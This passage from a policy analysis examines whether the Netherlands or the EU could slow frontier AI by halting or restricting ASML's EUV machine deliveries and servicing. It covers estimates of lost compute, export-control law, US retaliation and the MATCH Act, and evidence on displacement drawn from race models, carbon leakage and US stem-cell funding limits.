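Patel rounds this to three and a half. American data centres were on course to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, which would take the yearly output of 70 machines, or roughly a quarter of those in use. The estimate is rough, because not all of these chips are Rubins and it leaves out data centres in other countries. Patel also assumes the machines run at only about a third of ASML's official speed. Real chips often need longer exposures than the official figure implies, but if the machines run faster than Patel assumes, AI needs fewer of them.

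*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from Patel's firm, forecasts that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. AI's share of all EUV work is lower, because 3-nanometre is only one of the process families that use EUV. That share could plausibly be anywhere from half to 80% by 2028.

Phone makers would lose wafer supply first, because AI companies' chips earn much more and the companies can usually outbid them. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers that phone makers were due to get in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips, if memory and packaging were available.

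### If deliveries stop but servicing continues

After an EUV machine leaves the Netherlands, reassembling and testing it takes many months, and only then can it start adding to AI compute. Making the chips takes more time. Epoch AI estimates that factories make an AI chip's logic about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and ASML says turning a wafer into chips can take up to six months. Data centres take less than a year to build, but companies can build them while the factory is making the chips.

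The estimates below assume that ASML delivers its last EUV machine at the end of 2026.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in use at the end of 2026 | 340 | Patel's estimate plus a year's output |
| Deliveries without a stop | 85 in 2027, then 110 a year | ASML's plans, with no growth after 2028 |
| Time from delivery to working AI compute | One year | Six months to install, six to make and install chips |
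| Largest share of EUV capacity AI could take | 90% | Slightly above the 86% forecast for 3-nanometre wafers |

New compute in 2030 would then depend on the machines in use during 2029, an average of 590 without a stop and 340 with one. That is a 42% loss of EUV capacity. The AI industry's loss would be smaller because it could take capacity from others:

**AI's loss = 1 − (0.9 × share of EUV capacity remaining ÷ share AI would have used)**

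A negative result means that AI loses nothing.

| Year new compute comes online | EUV capacity lost | AI's loss if it would have used half | AI's loss if it would have used 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 11% | None | None |
| 2029 | 29% | None | 20% |
| 2030 | 42% | None | 35% |
| 2031 | 51% | 13% | 45% |

Where the table shows no loss for AI, other buyers bear the entire loss. If AI would have used half of the capacity in 2030, the makers of phones, laptops and ordinary servers would have the output of 45 machines instead of 295. Governments would probably intervene before the shortage became that severe, perhaps by reserving wafers for other uses, and AI would then lose compute sooner. Most chips in cars and household appliances don't need EUV, so they would be much less affected.

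These estimates of the loss could be too low, because new machines print faster than older ones that haven't been upgraded. They could also be too high, because other shortages may limit AI compute first. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC won't have enough cleanroom space to meet demand for the next two years, and the machines can't produce chips outside these dust-free halls. Memory supply could be another limit. Patel expects ASML's output to become the main limit only in 2028 or 2029. Chipmakers could recover part of the loss by reviving older DUV factories.

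Exempting existing orders would remove most of the effect. If deliveries continued as planned through 2028, ending them after that would not reduce new AI compute in 2030 and would reduce it by at most 14% in 2031.

### If servicing stops too

ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales. If it withdrew its engineers and spare parts, the existing machines would begin to fail, but there is no public estimate of how fast. TSMC has its own skilled engineers and could take parts from some machines to keep others running. It would have more trouble replacing parts that only ASML's suppliers make.

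Suppose, for illustration, that between a quarter and half of the remaining capacity failed each year from January 2027. By the end of 2028, chipmakers would have the equivalent of 85 to 191 working machines instead of 535. Even if 90% of the remaining capacity went to AI, AI would get 36% to 82% less new compute than expected. The effect would also come sooner than if only deliveries stopped, because output would begin to fall within months and the shortfall in chips would begin about 16 weeks later.

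Chips already in data centres don't need ASML's machines to keep working, so the world's total AI compute would still grow even under the harshest assumption, but much more slowly.

According to PauseAI, ASML has installed a way to shut its machines down remotely. If Europe could use it, doing so would stop production of leading-edge chips almost at once. It would be useful mainly as an emergency measure, because companies and hospitals waiting for new servers would be cut off along with the AI laboratories.

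### How far AI would fall behind

Compute has other sources of growth besides new machines. On ASML's plans, the number of machines grows by about 25% a year and their speed by 8%. If better chip design gets 40% more computing out of each wafer every year, which is an assumption, then new AI compute grows each year by a factor of

**1.25 × 1.08 × 1.4 ≈ 1.9**

This is less than half the fourfold growth used for illustration so far. To reach fourfold growth, AI's share of the wafers would also have to double every year, from a quarter in 2026 to all of them in 2028. Total AI compute would therefore have to grow more slowly after 2028 even if Europe did nothing, although a laboratory could still enlarge its biggest training runs by giving them more of its chips.

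Once AI had taken all the capacity it could, stopping deliveries would reduce growth in new compute from about 90% a year to about 50%. If ASML also stopped servicing its machines, upgrades would end and machines would fail. New compute would then grow by about 5% a year if a quarter of the capacity failed annually, or shrink by 30% a year if half did.

With growth of 90% a year, losing 35% of new compute in 2030 would put that year's additions about 8 months behind schedule. Under the more favourable assumption about AI's share, there would be no delay in 2030. By 2031 the delay would be about 2.5 to 11 months. If servicing stopped as well, the delay would be 8 to 32 months by spring 2029. Total compute would be less far behind in each case, because it includes chips from earlier years.

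The delay in AI's abilities would probably be shorter than the delay in compute, since developers also find ways to do more with the same chips. If better algorithms tripled the value of each unit of compute every year, again an illustrative figure, the eight-month delay in compute in 2030 would delay abilities by three months. The delay would be longer if a shortage of chips also slowed the search for better algorithms, as *Europe 2031* argues. Stopping deliveries in January 2027 would therefore delay frontier AI very little before 2029 and by zero to eight months in 2030.

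## Who could use the ASML lever, and what would follow

A government that stopped ASML's deliveries would have to keep the ban in place for years before frontier AI slowed much. The Dutch government has the legal power to refuse many of these exports, but its ability to withstand the response, especially from the United States, is much less certain.

### Who decides on an export licence

ASML exports its machines under the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821. Each member state decides on export licences for its own companies, so the Dutch minister for foreign trade is responsible for ASML's licences. The European Commission cannot issue or refuse licences.

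EUV machines are on the EU's common list of controlled goods, so ASML needs permission to send one anywhere outside the EU. A general authorisation in the EU regulation covers most listed goods sent to the United States and a few other close partners. ASML has to register and report what it ships there, but it doesn't need approval for each machine. Taiwan and South Korea are not among these partners, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to sell there, either for a single order or for repeated deliveries. The Dutch government can suspend or revoke these licences.

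A Dutch minister could therefore block the export of a machine to TSMC's factories in Taiwan more easily than to its factory in Arizona. To stop sales to the United States, the EU would probably have to change the general authorisation, or the Dutch government would have to find another legal basis.

The regulation requires a government deciding on a licence for listed goods to consider its foreign and security policy, how the buyer will use the goods, and the risk that they will end up with someone else. Article 9 allows a member state to add its own controls on unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights.

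The Dutch government used Article 9 in 2023 to restrict exports of the country's most advanced DUV machines. In *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures*, Poli (2023) quotes three aims from the minister's letter to parliament: keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoiding long-term strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. The minister formally justified the measure on grounds of national and international security, but technological leadership is as much an economic aim as a security one. Poli, a professor of EU law at Pisa, concludes that the government stayed within its powers, but thinks member states should coordinate such decisions with the rest of the EU.

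The regulation does not list AI risk as a ground for refusing exports, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it could count as one. A government could reasonably argue that it does. It could cite a 1995 ruling in which the EU's highest court accepted that public security includes a country's external security, and that a serious disturbance to peaceful relations between states can threaten that security. It could also cite the systemic risks that the AI Act already recognises.

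The government would have more trouble showing that its measure was proportionate, meaning suited to its aim and no more restrictive than necessary. A complete refusal to supply TSMC would also affect the supply of chips for phones and hospital servers, and ASML's lawyers could point out that Europeans still buy chips from the same factories. A condition that applied only to unsafe frontier development would be easier to defend in court, but it would depend on tracking chips through several resellers.

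The Dutch government can often control the spare parts and software used to service ASML's machines, because they are exports. But the regulation covers technical assistance, such as a repair by an ASML engineer in Taiwan, mainly where it could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. The Dutch parliament would probably have to pass a new law before the government could order ASML's engineers home.

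### American parts and American law

ASML could not build its machines without the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, and another subsidiary makes inspection tools in San Jose. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. Dylan notes that the company also builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

American export law also applies to some goods that foreign companies make. One test, called the de minimis rule, depends on how much of a product's value comes from American parts and software that are themselves under export control:

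**American share = value of controlled American content ÷ price of the product**

If controlled American content makes up more than a threshold share of a product's value, the seller needs American permission wherever an American exporter would need it. The threshold is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries, so a $200 million machine could contain $50 million of controlled American content and still be exempt in most cases. But the United States has lowered the threshold to zero for some sensitive products.

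The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to foreign goods produced with American technology or software, with no minimum share of American content. Engineers design almost all advanced chips with American software, and ASML's machines contain many chips, so the rule can cover practically everything ASML makes.

These rules let the United States stop ASML from selling machines to China, but not force it to sell them to Taiwan. If the Dutch government withheld EUV machines and the US government responded by withholding light sources, ASML would build fewer machines and the shortage of AI chips would get worse. The US government could also take control of ASML's American factories, but it would still lack the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and the final assembly in the Netherlands, so it would be more likely to retaliate in other areas, such as trade, finance or military support.

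### The negotiations of 2022 to 2024

The United States and the Netherlands spent two years negotiating over sales of DUV machines to China. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, reconstructed these talks from interviews with former senior officials on both sides. Much of the detailed negotiation concerned how precisely a machine aligns each new pattern with the one beneath it, which matters especially in factories without EUV.

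| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asks allies to follow |
| January 2023 | Both | Reach an unpublished deal on DUV machines |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for DUV machines that align layers to within 1.5 nanometres |
| October 2023 | United States | Sets a zero threshold for less precise machines (1.5 to 2.4 nanometres) going to advanced Chinese factories |
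| January 2024 | Netherlands | Revokes licences for two of the more precise models |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over licensing of the less precise machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Uses the foreign direct product rule to control ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

Some of this looks like Dutch influence. The October 2022 controls hurt American equipment makers, particularly Lam Research, before any ally had agreed to act. Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, said allies had wanted to see that the United States had "skin in the game", and called the controls a down payment. The controls also addressed a Dutch complaint that American equipment was helping Chinese factories manage without EUV.

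ASML also gained time. In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that let the company keep shipping the newly restricted machines until January. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023 may have suited the Dutch government, because it could tell China that the United States had forced it to act.

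Dylan finds the evidence against Dutch influence stronger. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to set back Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so most of what looked like successful Dutch delay was planned. The licences of September 2023 were an exception, but when American officials discovered them, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, confronted ASML's chief executive, and the Dutch government revoked licences for two models soon afterwards. One former American official told Dylan that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to".

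In September 2024, the Dutch government took over licensing of ASML's less precise machines, which had already needed American permission. ASML expected no effect on its earnings, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024). The Dutch government regained the right to license these exports by adopting the policy the United States wanted.

The former officials also explained why the United States had not used the foreign direct product rule against ASML from the beginning. The main reason was that the Biden administration valued its alliances. Some had also worried that foreign companies would remove American parts from their products, as satellite makers had tried to do. None of the former American officials mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation. One called the rule a "pistol on the table", and several regretted that they had not moved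 faster.

That finding is striking, since ASML was already the only source of EUV machines. But the study was small, took a few weeks, and relies on what officials remember and are willing to tell. The talks were also about getting the Dutch to sell less to China, which is quite different from slowing AI, and the Dutch government never threatened to stop sales to American companies or their suppliers. American officials may have ignored the possibility because nobody raised it. A government that thought AI endangered its own population would also accept larger losses than one protecting a company's sales in China.

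The study may also overstate how strong the Dutch position would be in a real confrontation. American officials who cared about alliances showed restraint toward a friendly government with a modest disagreement. They would have much less reason for restraint if that government were trying to hold back the American AI industry. Chinese laboratories would lose nothing directly, because China already can't buy EUV machines.

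### What the Netherlands would need

Dylan concludes that a middle-sized country has real leverage only under three conditions. It must control something that a leading power cannot easily replace. Cutting off access must harm the leading power more than it harms the country. And the country must be able to withstand retaliation for as long as the dispute lasts.

EUV machines satisfy the condition on replacement until at least about 2030. The condition on costs is harder to judge because the two sides would suffer losses at different times. EUV machines made up about €25 billion of ASML's backlog at the end of 2025, and ASML spends around €16 billion a year on suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. ASML and its suppliers would start losing money within weeks of a stop, while American laboratories would lose little compute before 2029. Share prices would fall much sooner,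 which might put some pressure on the US government, but the Dutch government would have to defend the Dutch losses for about two years before it could show that AI had slowed.

A long stop would also weaken ASML itself. In *The Limits of Leverage*, the blogger guywj notes that ASML keeps its technical lead by working closely with a few leading customers and learning from their data. If it lost those customers, it would have less money for research and less information about what to improve.

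The condition on retaliation is the one the Netherlands is least able to meet alone. The country relies on the United States for defence, cloud computing and much of its financial infrastructure. The suspension of Anthropic's top models in June 2026 also showed that an American order can immediately cut off Europeans' access to AI. One of Dylan's interviewees doubted that the Dutch could win if the two countries kept retaliating against each other.

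### Nexperia and the speed of retaliation

The Dutch government learned in 2025 how quickly retaliation can work. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. That summer it began moving production know-how from the Netherlands to China and placed unusually large orders with WingSkySemi, a struggling Chinese company, according to Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026).

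At the end of September the Dutch minister of economic affairs intervened at Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure essential supplies. The government froze Nexperia's assets but did not take ownership of it. A Dutch court then removed the company's Chinese chief executive.

China responded within days by blocking exports of Nexperia's finished chips. The company made many of its wafers in Hamburg but sent them to Dongguan, in southern China, to be cut into chips and packaged. European carmakers could not get these chips even though the Hamburg factory could keep running. They had few replacements ready and warned that they might have to stop production lines.

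The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, about seven weeks after intervening. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government explained that it had held constructive meetings with the Chinese authorities, who were by then letting some chips through again.

China won the suspension because carmakers would have run out of Nexperia's chips long before other suppliers could deliver, even though those chips are far easier to make than EUV machines. In a dispute over ASML, the Netherlands' own measure would take years to have much effect, while the United States could retaliate in a way that hurt immediately.

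The block also did the most harm to people who had not caused it. Much of the threatened damage was to German carmakers, whose government had not made the decision about Nexperia. If the Dutch government withheld ASML's machines, other EU members might face American retaliation for a decision they had no part in, and would probably press the Dutch to back down.

### Pooling control at EU level

Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, is more optimistic about ASML's value to Europe. It argues that the EU should stop trying to make every kind of chip at home and instead aim to control things that others cannot do without. The United States needs Dutch cooperation for its restrictions on China to work, which gives Europe some influence over them. As a supplier of essential machines, Europe can also threaten to retaliate if others cut off its supplies. Countries that depend on European machines have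 a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and well supplied.

The argument is that Europe should be able to deter others and have a say in their plans. ASML may be quite useful for both, and neither requires Europe to stop deliveries. Slowing AI would require far more, because American companies would have to give up something they want badly.

Casteels (2026) replies in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that Bruegel confuses Europe with the Netherlands. Each member state controls its own exports, and the United States prefers to negotiate with one capital at a time. Less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, so almost all its important customers are elsewhere. The Dutch government has restricted ASML twice, in 2019 and 2023, both times under American pressure. Guywj suggests that having ASML has led other governments to pressure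 the Dutch more.

Bruegel recognises part of this problem. It notes that if EU countries decided on export controls together, they could spread the burden of any countermeasures and would be harder to pressure individually. But controls depend on intelligence, which national agencies hold, and on officials who know the companies well. Bruegel therefore suggests a compromise based on how the EU reviews foreign investment. Member states would still make the decisions, but they would share information and consult one another, and the Commission would give its opinion on cases that affected several countries.

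This arrangement could help the Dutch resist American demands, because they could point to consultations with 26 other governments. It would not let the EU stop ASML's exports over Dutch objections. It might also make a Dutch decision to slow AI less likely, since other members would have a formal chance to argue against it. Full EU control could in theory override the Dutch, but member states would have to give up a power they regard as part of national security.

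The EU has one instrument that could restrict ASML's exports without a Dutch licensing decision. Under its 2023 anti-coercion law, member states can decide by qualified majority that a foreign country is using economic pressure to force a policy on the EU or one of its members. The Commission can then impose measures, including export restrictions. These measures must respond to the coercion and end when it ends, so they could be useful in a trade dispute with the United States but are poorly suited to a lasting limit on AI.

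### The MATCH Act

The Netherlands is now in such a dispute, though it wants ASML's exports to continue. In April 2026 members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware). The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on their companies. According to Casteels, the bill as introduced would extend the foreign direct product rule to any machine with even one American component.

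The bill would cost ASML a lot of money. China supplied 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing its machines in China would cut revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That would be nearly €5 billion a year. The company could also face legal trouble in China, which has rules against obeying some foreign sanctions.

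In June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to lobby Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress against a bill on chip exports to China (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). But the bill gained support in the autumn, after reports about the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. In November the Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would not have its policies dictated to it. His priority was to get the export bill removed from the annual defence bill, because Congress was very likely to pass the defence bill (Xinhua, 2026, *The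 Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*).

The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, arguing that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead the United States wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

Sjoerdsma has sought help from Germany, France and the European Commission. If the bill passes, he plans to ask the United States not to enforce it and to work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly through countermeasures. This comes from a Reuters report that Ma (2026) cites in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Sjoerdsma does not appear to have named any countermeasures or threatened to withhold machines from American customers. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, has also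 criticised the bill, saying allies should agree on export restrictions together.

In early December it briefly looked as though the Dutch campaign might delay the MATCH Act. Senator Ruben Gallego said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026). But the text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, included the act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) cites Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who said Congress had softened the act but that it would still stop companies from using American technology in several advanced tools they can currently sell to China. The House could vote on the defence bill that week.

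Dutch lobbying may have helped soften the bill, but it is unclear how much, since Japanese and American companies also had an interest in it. The dispute shows that the Dutch government is far from using ASML to slow AI. It is treating the possible loss of about 15% of ASML's revenue as a threat to the national interest. Stopping deliveries to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would put far more revenue at risk, and the Dutch government would be choosing that loss itself.

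### Using ASML to reach an agreement

Van Gerven argues in the trade magazine Bits&Chips that only international agreements can restrain AI, and the Dutch government's weak position supports this view. The government probably couldn't maintain a stop long enough to matter. Even a successful stop would delay AI by months and wouldn't settle what developers are allowed to do afterwards.

Supporters of using ASML could reply that persuasion alone rarely produces agreements. If the United States and China began to negotiate limits on AI, Europe would have little to offer as a developer of models, but it could promise steady deliveries to countries that accepted the limits and refuse machines to those that did not. The Netherlands would be in a stronger position if it acted with Germany, where Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf the lasers for EUV machines, and with Japan, which supplies other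 essential chipmaking equipment. The United States would find it harder to pressure three governments than one, and it would lose more by retaliating.

This reply is plausible but depends heavily on timing. If American leaders already wanted limits and worried mainly about others cheating, control over ASML's machines could make an agreement more attractive to them. If they opposed any limits, a European threat would probably lead to another trade dispute, and the experience of 2022 to 2024 suggests that the Dutch would give way.

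ASML could also help governments verify an agreement to limit compute. Any such limit would require them to know how many advanced chips the world can make. Lutnick told ASML's executives in the summer of 2026 that one of the company's EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied it and said it could account for every EUV machine it had installed, because the machines send data back to the company. Inspectors could use the same data to check how many machines each country had and whether they were running. The Dutch government could offer this data without stopping deliveries or threatening to.

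## Whether restraint in one place speeds up work elsewhere

Withholding ASML's machines would at least affect the companies at the frontier. Most other restrictions Europe could impose would mainly affect Europeans, and the usual objection is that others would then do the work, perhaps with less care. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Katja Grace, 2023) describes the worry that slowing down would give less responsible developers an advantage.

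This objection could refer to any of three effects. Researchers, firms and money might move to places without the rule. Rivals already based elsewhere might work faster because they see a chance to catch up. Chips and ideas might also accumulate during a pause, and developers might then use them all at once when it ends. The first two effects increase displacement, the share of lost work that others make up, while the third shortens the overall delay once the pause ends.

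### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the racing argument into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

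**score = capability − safety**

The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A disaster gives every team 0. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability a team can have determines how much caution reduces its chance of winning the race. If the maximum is low, a weak but reckless team can beat a strong, careful one. If it is high, the more capable team usually wins, and teams gain less by skimping on precautions.

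When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford this much safety, up to a limit of 1:

**leader's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity**

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2 to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to reduce its safety that far. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would do better by overtaking it.

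In this version of the model, nothing changes when a team in third place or lower withdraws, because the leader still has the same lead over the second team. With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, going from five teams to four lowers the average risk of disaster from 83% to 80%. The whole improvement comes from cases where the second team leaves, in which the average risk falls to 67%. The exact percentages depend on invented units, but they show how much the withdrawing team's position matters.

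A team's withdrawal has a wider effect if no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each remaining team then has a better chance of winning and more to lose from a disaster, so all of them become more careful. Frontier AI is closer to the case where capabilities are public, since developers publish test results and outsiders rank the models. If Mistral gave up frontier work, OpenAI and Google would have little reason to change their precautions. If Europe caught up and took second place, the leader could become less careful.

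Withholding ASML's machines could also have that effect, because American developers would lose far more chips than Chinese ones. A delay of up to eight months in 2030 could erase most of the American lead of three to nine months, and in the model a smaller lead means less safety. Chinese developers would slow down somewhat too, because they rent foreign chips and learn from American models, so the lead might shrink by less than the delay.

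The model does not include time, so it can show why racing makes teams less careful but not how much sooner they finish. It also assumes that teams learn nothing from one another and that one winner takes everything.

### Carbon leakage

Economists have measured displacement most thoroughly in climate policy. When one region makes companies pay for their carbon emissions, some production may move to places where emissions are free. The usual measure of this is

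**leakage rate = increase in emissions elsewhere ÷ reduction in the regulated region**

At 100%, the policy achieves nothing for the climate. The rate can also be negative, for instance if cleaner technology spreads abroad.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of schemes in which companies trade a limited number of emission permits. In 25 modelling studies, the predicted leakage rate, meaning the share of a scheme's emission cuts offset by increases elsewhere, ranged from −8.25% to 90% and averaged 27%. The rate fell by almost five percentage points for each additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covered, because production had fewer places to move to.

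Studies of what companies actually did mostly found less leakage than feared. Emissions trading schemes had no statistically significant effect on international trade overall, and there was little sign that multinational companies in Europe had shifted emissions to their foreign branches. One reason is that governments gave vulnerable industries many free permits. Energy was also a small part of many companies' costs, and some could pass the extra cost on to customers. But these studies cannot measure leakage through the whole economy. If Europe burns less coal, for example, coal becomes cheaper and others may burn more.

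Chen and colleagues found significant leakage of investment from both the EU's scheme and China's regional pilots, particularly in industries that can relocate easily. The carbon price in the Chinese pilots averaged only about $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide, so a low price did not guarantee that companies would stay. A factory owner who has already paid for a plant may keep it running but build the next one elsewhere, and an AI company could do the same with data centres. Low leakage in the first few years of a rule is therefore only weak evidence about its long-term effect.

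For AI in Europe, though, the leakage rate makes little difference. Even with no leakage, halting the region's 5% share of world compute would cause only about a two-week delay if compute grows fourfold a year.

### The American limits on stem cell research

Scientists can often move their work more easily than steelmakers can. Embryonic stem cells can develop into many kinds of cell, but obtaining a new supply, called a line, usually means destroying a human embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to lines that already existed. Research on new lines remained legal with private or state money, but most academic biomedical research in the United States depended on federal funds. Bush said that more than 60 lines would qualify, but only 21 did five years later (Levine 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*).

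Working around the limits was expensive. Scientists had to raise private money and set up separate laboratories with their own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his effort in the field because of this, as The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reported.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated that American stem cell research output fell 35–40% below the level expected without the policy. They counted later papers that cited the field's founding work, and compared them with papers on RNA interference, another biological breakthrough of 1998 that the policy did not affect. American output was 59% lower relative to foreign output in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. By the end of that period, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners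 led the recovery.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall decline. In its count of 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells, 34% of the authorship was American, the same share as in papers on RNA interference. The two results may differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The United States looks weaker when researchers count papers that cite the early breakthroughs than when they count papers that derive or use the cells.

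The policy did seem to affect the work it targeted. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, found that the American share of research on deriving new lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, while the shares of China, South Korea and Britain grew. But these figures appear to rest on very few contributions, about two of eight in the first period and five of 36 in the second. American scientists' output may have grown too, but much more slowly than other countries'.

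Some of that foreign growth was a response to American policy. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. Countries with permissive rules produced 54% of the papers on embryonic stem cells but 43% of those on other stem cells. Countries with tighter rules, such as Germany and Japan, produced 11% of the embryonic stem cell papers and 28% of the others. Their laws seem to have held back their research more than the American funding limit held back American research, and scientists elsewhere filled much of the gap.

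Companies show a similar pattern. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, counted new cell therapies entering development. Between 2002 and 2005, the annual number fell from 26 to ten at American companies and rose from five to 24 at foreign ones, so the world total rose slightly, from 31 to 34. The figures cover all cell therapies, and some of the foreign growth would probably have happened anyway. By 2006 American companies were ahead again.

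American states also funded stem cell research. In November 2004 California voters approved $3 billion over ten years, and in 2007 the states together provided $250 million. Vakili and colleagues think this money replaced some of the missing federal funds. It can't explain the start of the recovery, because Furman and colleagues found that little of it had arrived by then.

Scientists also found another method in 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto reprogrammed ordinary mouse cells to behave like embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka's group and an American one did the same with human cells in late 2007, as *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells and Their Potential for Basic and Clinical Sciences* recounts. By June 2024, searches of clinical trial registries returned 164 results for reprogrammed cells and 73 for embryonic ones, according to *Comparative analysis of regulations and studies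 on stem cell therapies*. Ethical limits probably made the new method more attractive, but scientists would have wanted it even without them, because it has the medical advantage that doctors can make the cells from the patient's own tissue.

The American funding limits did not stop stem cell research. *Standardization of Cell Culture Conditions and Routine Genomic Screening* counted 134 papers worldwide on human embryonic and similar stem cells in 1998 and 1,187 in 2007. Growth might have been faster without the limits, but they had no obvious lasting effect on the global pace, even though the United States led the field. Europe's position in AI is much weaker than America's was in stem cells, and frontier AI depends mostly on private money, so a similar limit on European public funding would probably affect the global pace even less.

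### How easily AI researchers could leave Europe

Fears of a mass departure of stem cell scientists drew on a few prominent cases. Roger Pedersen left California for Britain in 2001 and gave political uncertainty as a main reason, though he had decided to go before Bush announced the policy. In Levine's survey, stem cell scientists strongly preferred states with permissive rules, but people who say they would like to move often stay.

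*The mobility of elite life scientists* (Azoulay, Ganguli and Graff Zivin, 2017) studied the careers of 10,051 leading scientists. Researchers with more publications were more likely to move, while those with recent federal grants were less likely to, as were parents of adolescents, especially mothers. The quality of their colleagues also mattered. These ties would slow departures from Europe, but a ban on frontier research would weaken some of them by ending researchers' projects and dispersing their colleagues.

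Relocation could even speed up AI if researchers moved to laboratories with far more chips. Suppose a ban ended frontier research in Europe, and 40% of the researchers left for American companies, where each contributed three times as much as at home. Displacement would be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so American companies would gain more work than Europe lost. The net gain would be small because Europe has few frontier developers, but the ban would still have the opposite of its intended effect.

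A condition of sale would give researchers much less reason to leave, because it applies wherever a developer is based.

### When a leader holds back

Followers often depend on the developers they are trying to overtake, whose models they distill and whose published results show them which methods work. If the leaders stopped, followers could continue until they reached the same level, but would then have to find the way themselves. For a long pause, a rough estimate is

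**minimum delay at the frontier = lead over the best developer that keeps working**

If every American laboratory stopped for a year, and Chinese developers started six months behind and kept working at their old speed, the frontier would stand still for six months and then advance six months behind its previous schedule. The delay would be longer if Chinese progress had depended on American models, and shorter if Chinese developers sped up or obtained the chips that Americans had stopped using. If only European developers stopped, there might be no delay, because the leading companies would keep working.

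Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also questions whether rivals would want to exploit a leader's restraint. In an ordinary arms race, one side can win by getting ahead, but with AI the winner may be the AI. Developers say they are racing and act like it, yet Grace argues that going fast is not clearly good for them even if they are selfish. If developers hurry mainly because they expect others to, a leader that slows down gives them less reason to hurry.

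The race model suggests when this would work. A rival gains by overtaking a careful leader only if

**safety of the rival's hurried AI > (1 − enmity) × safety of the leader's AI**

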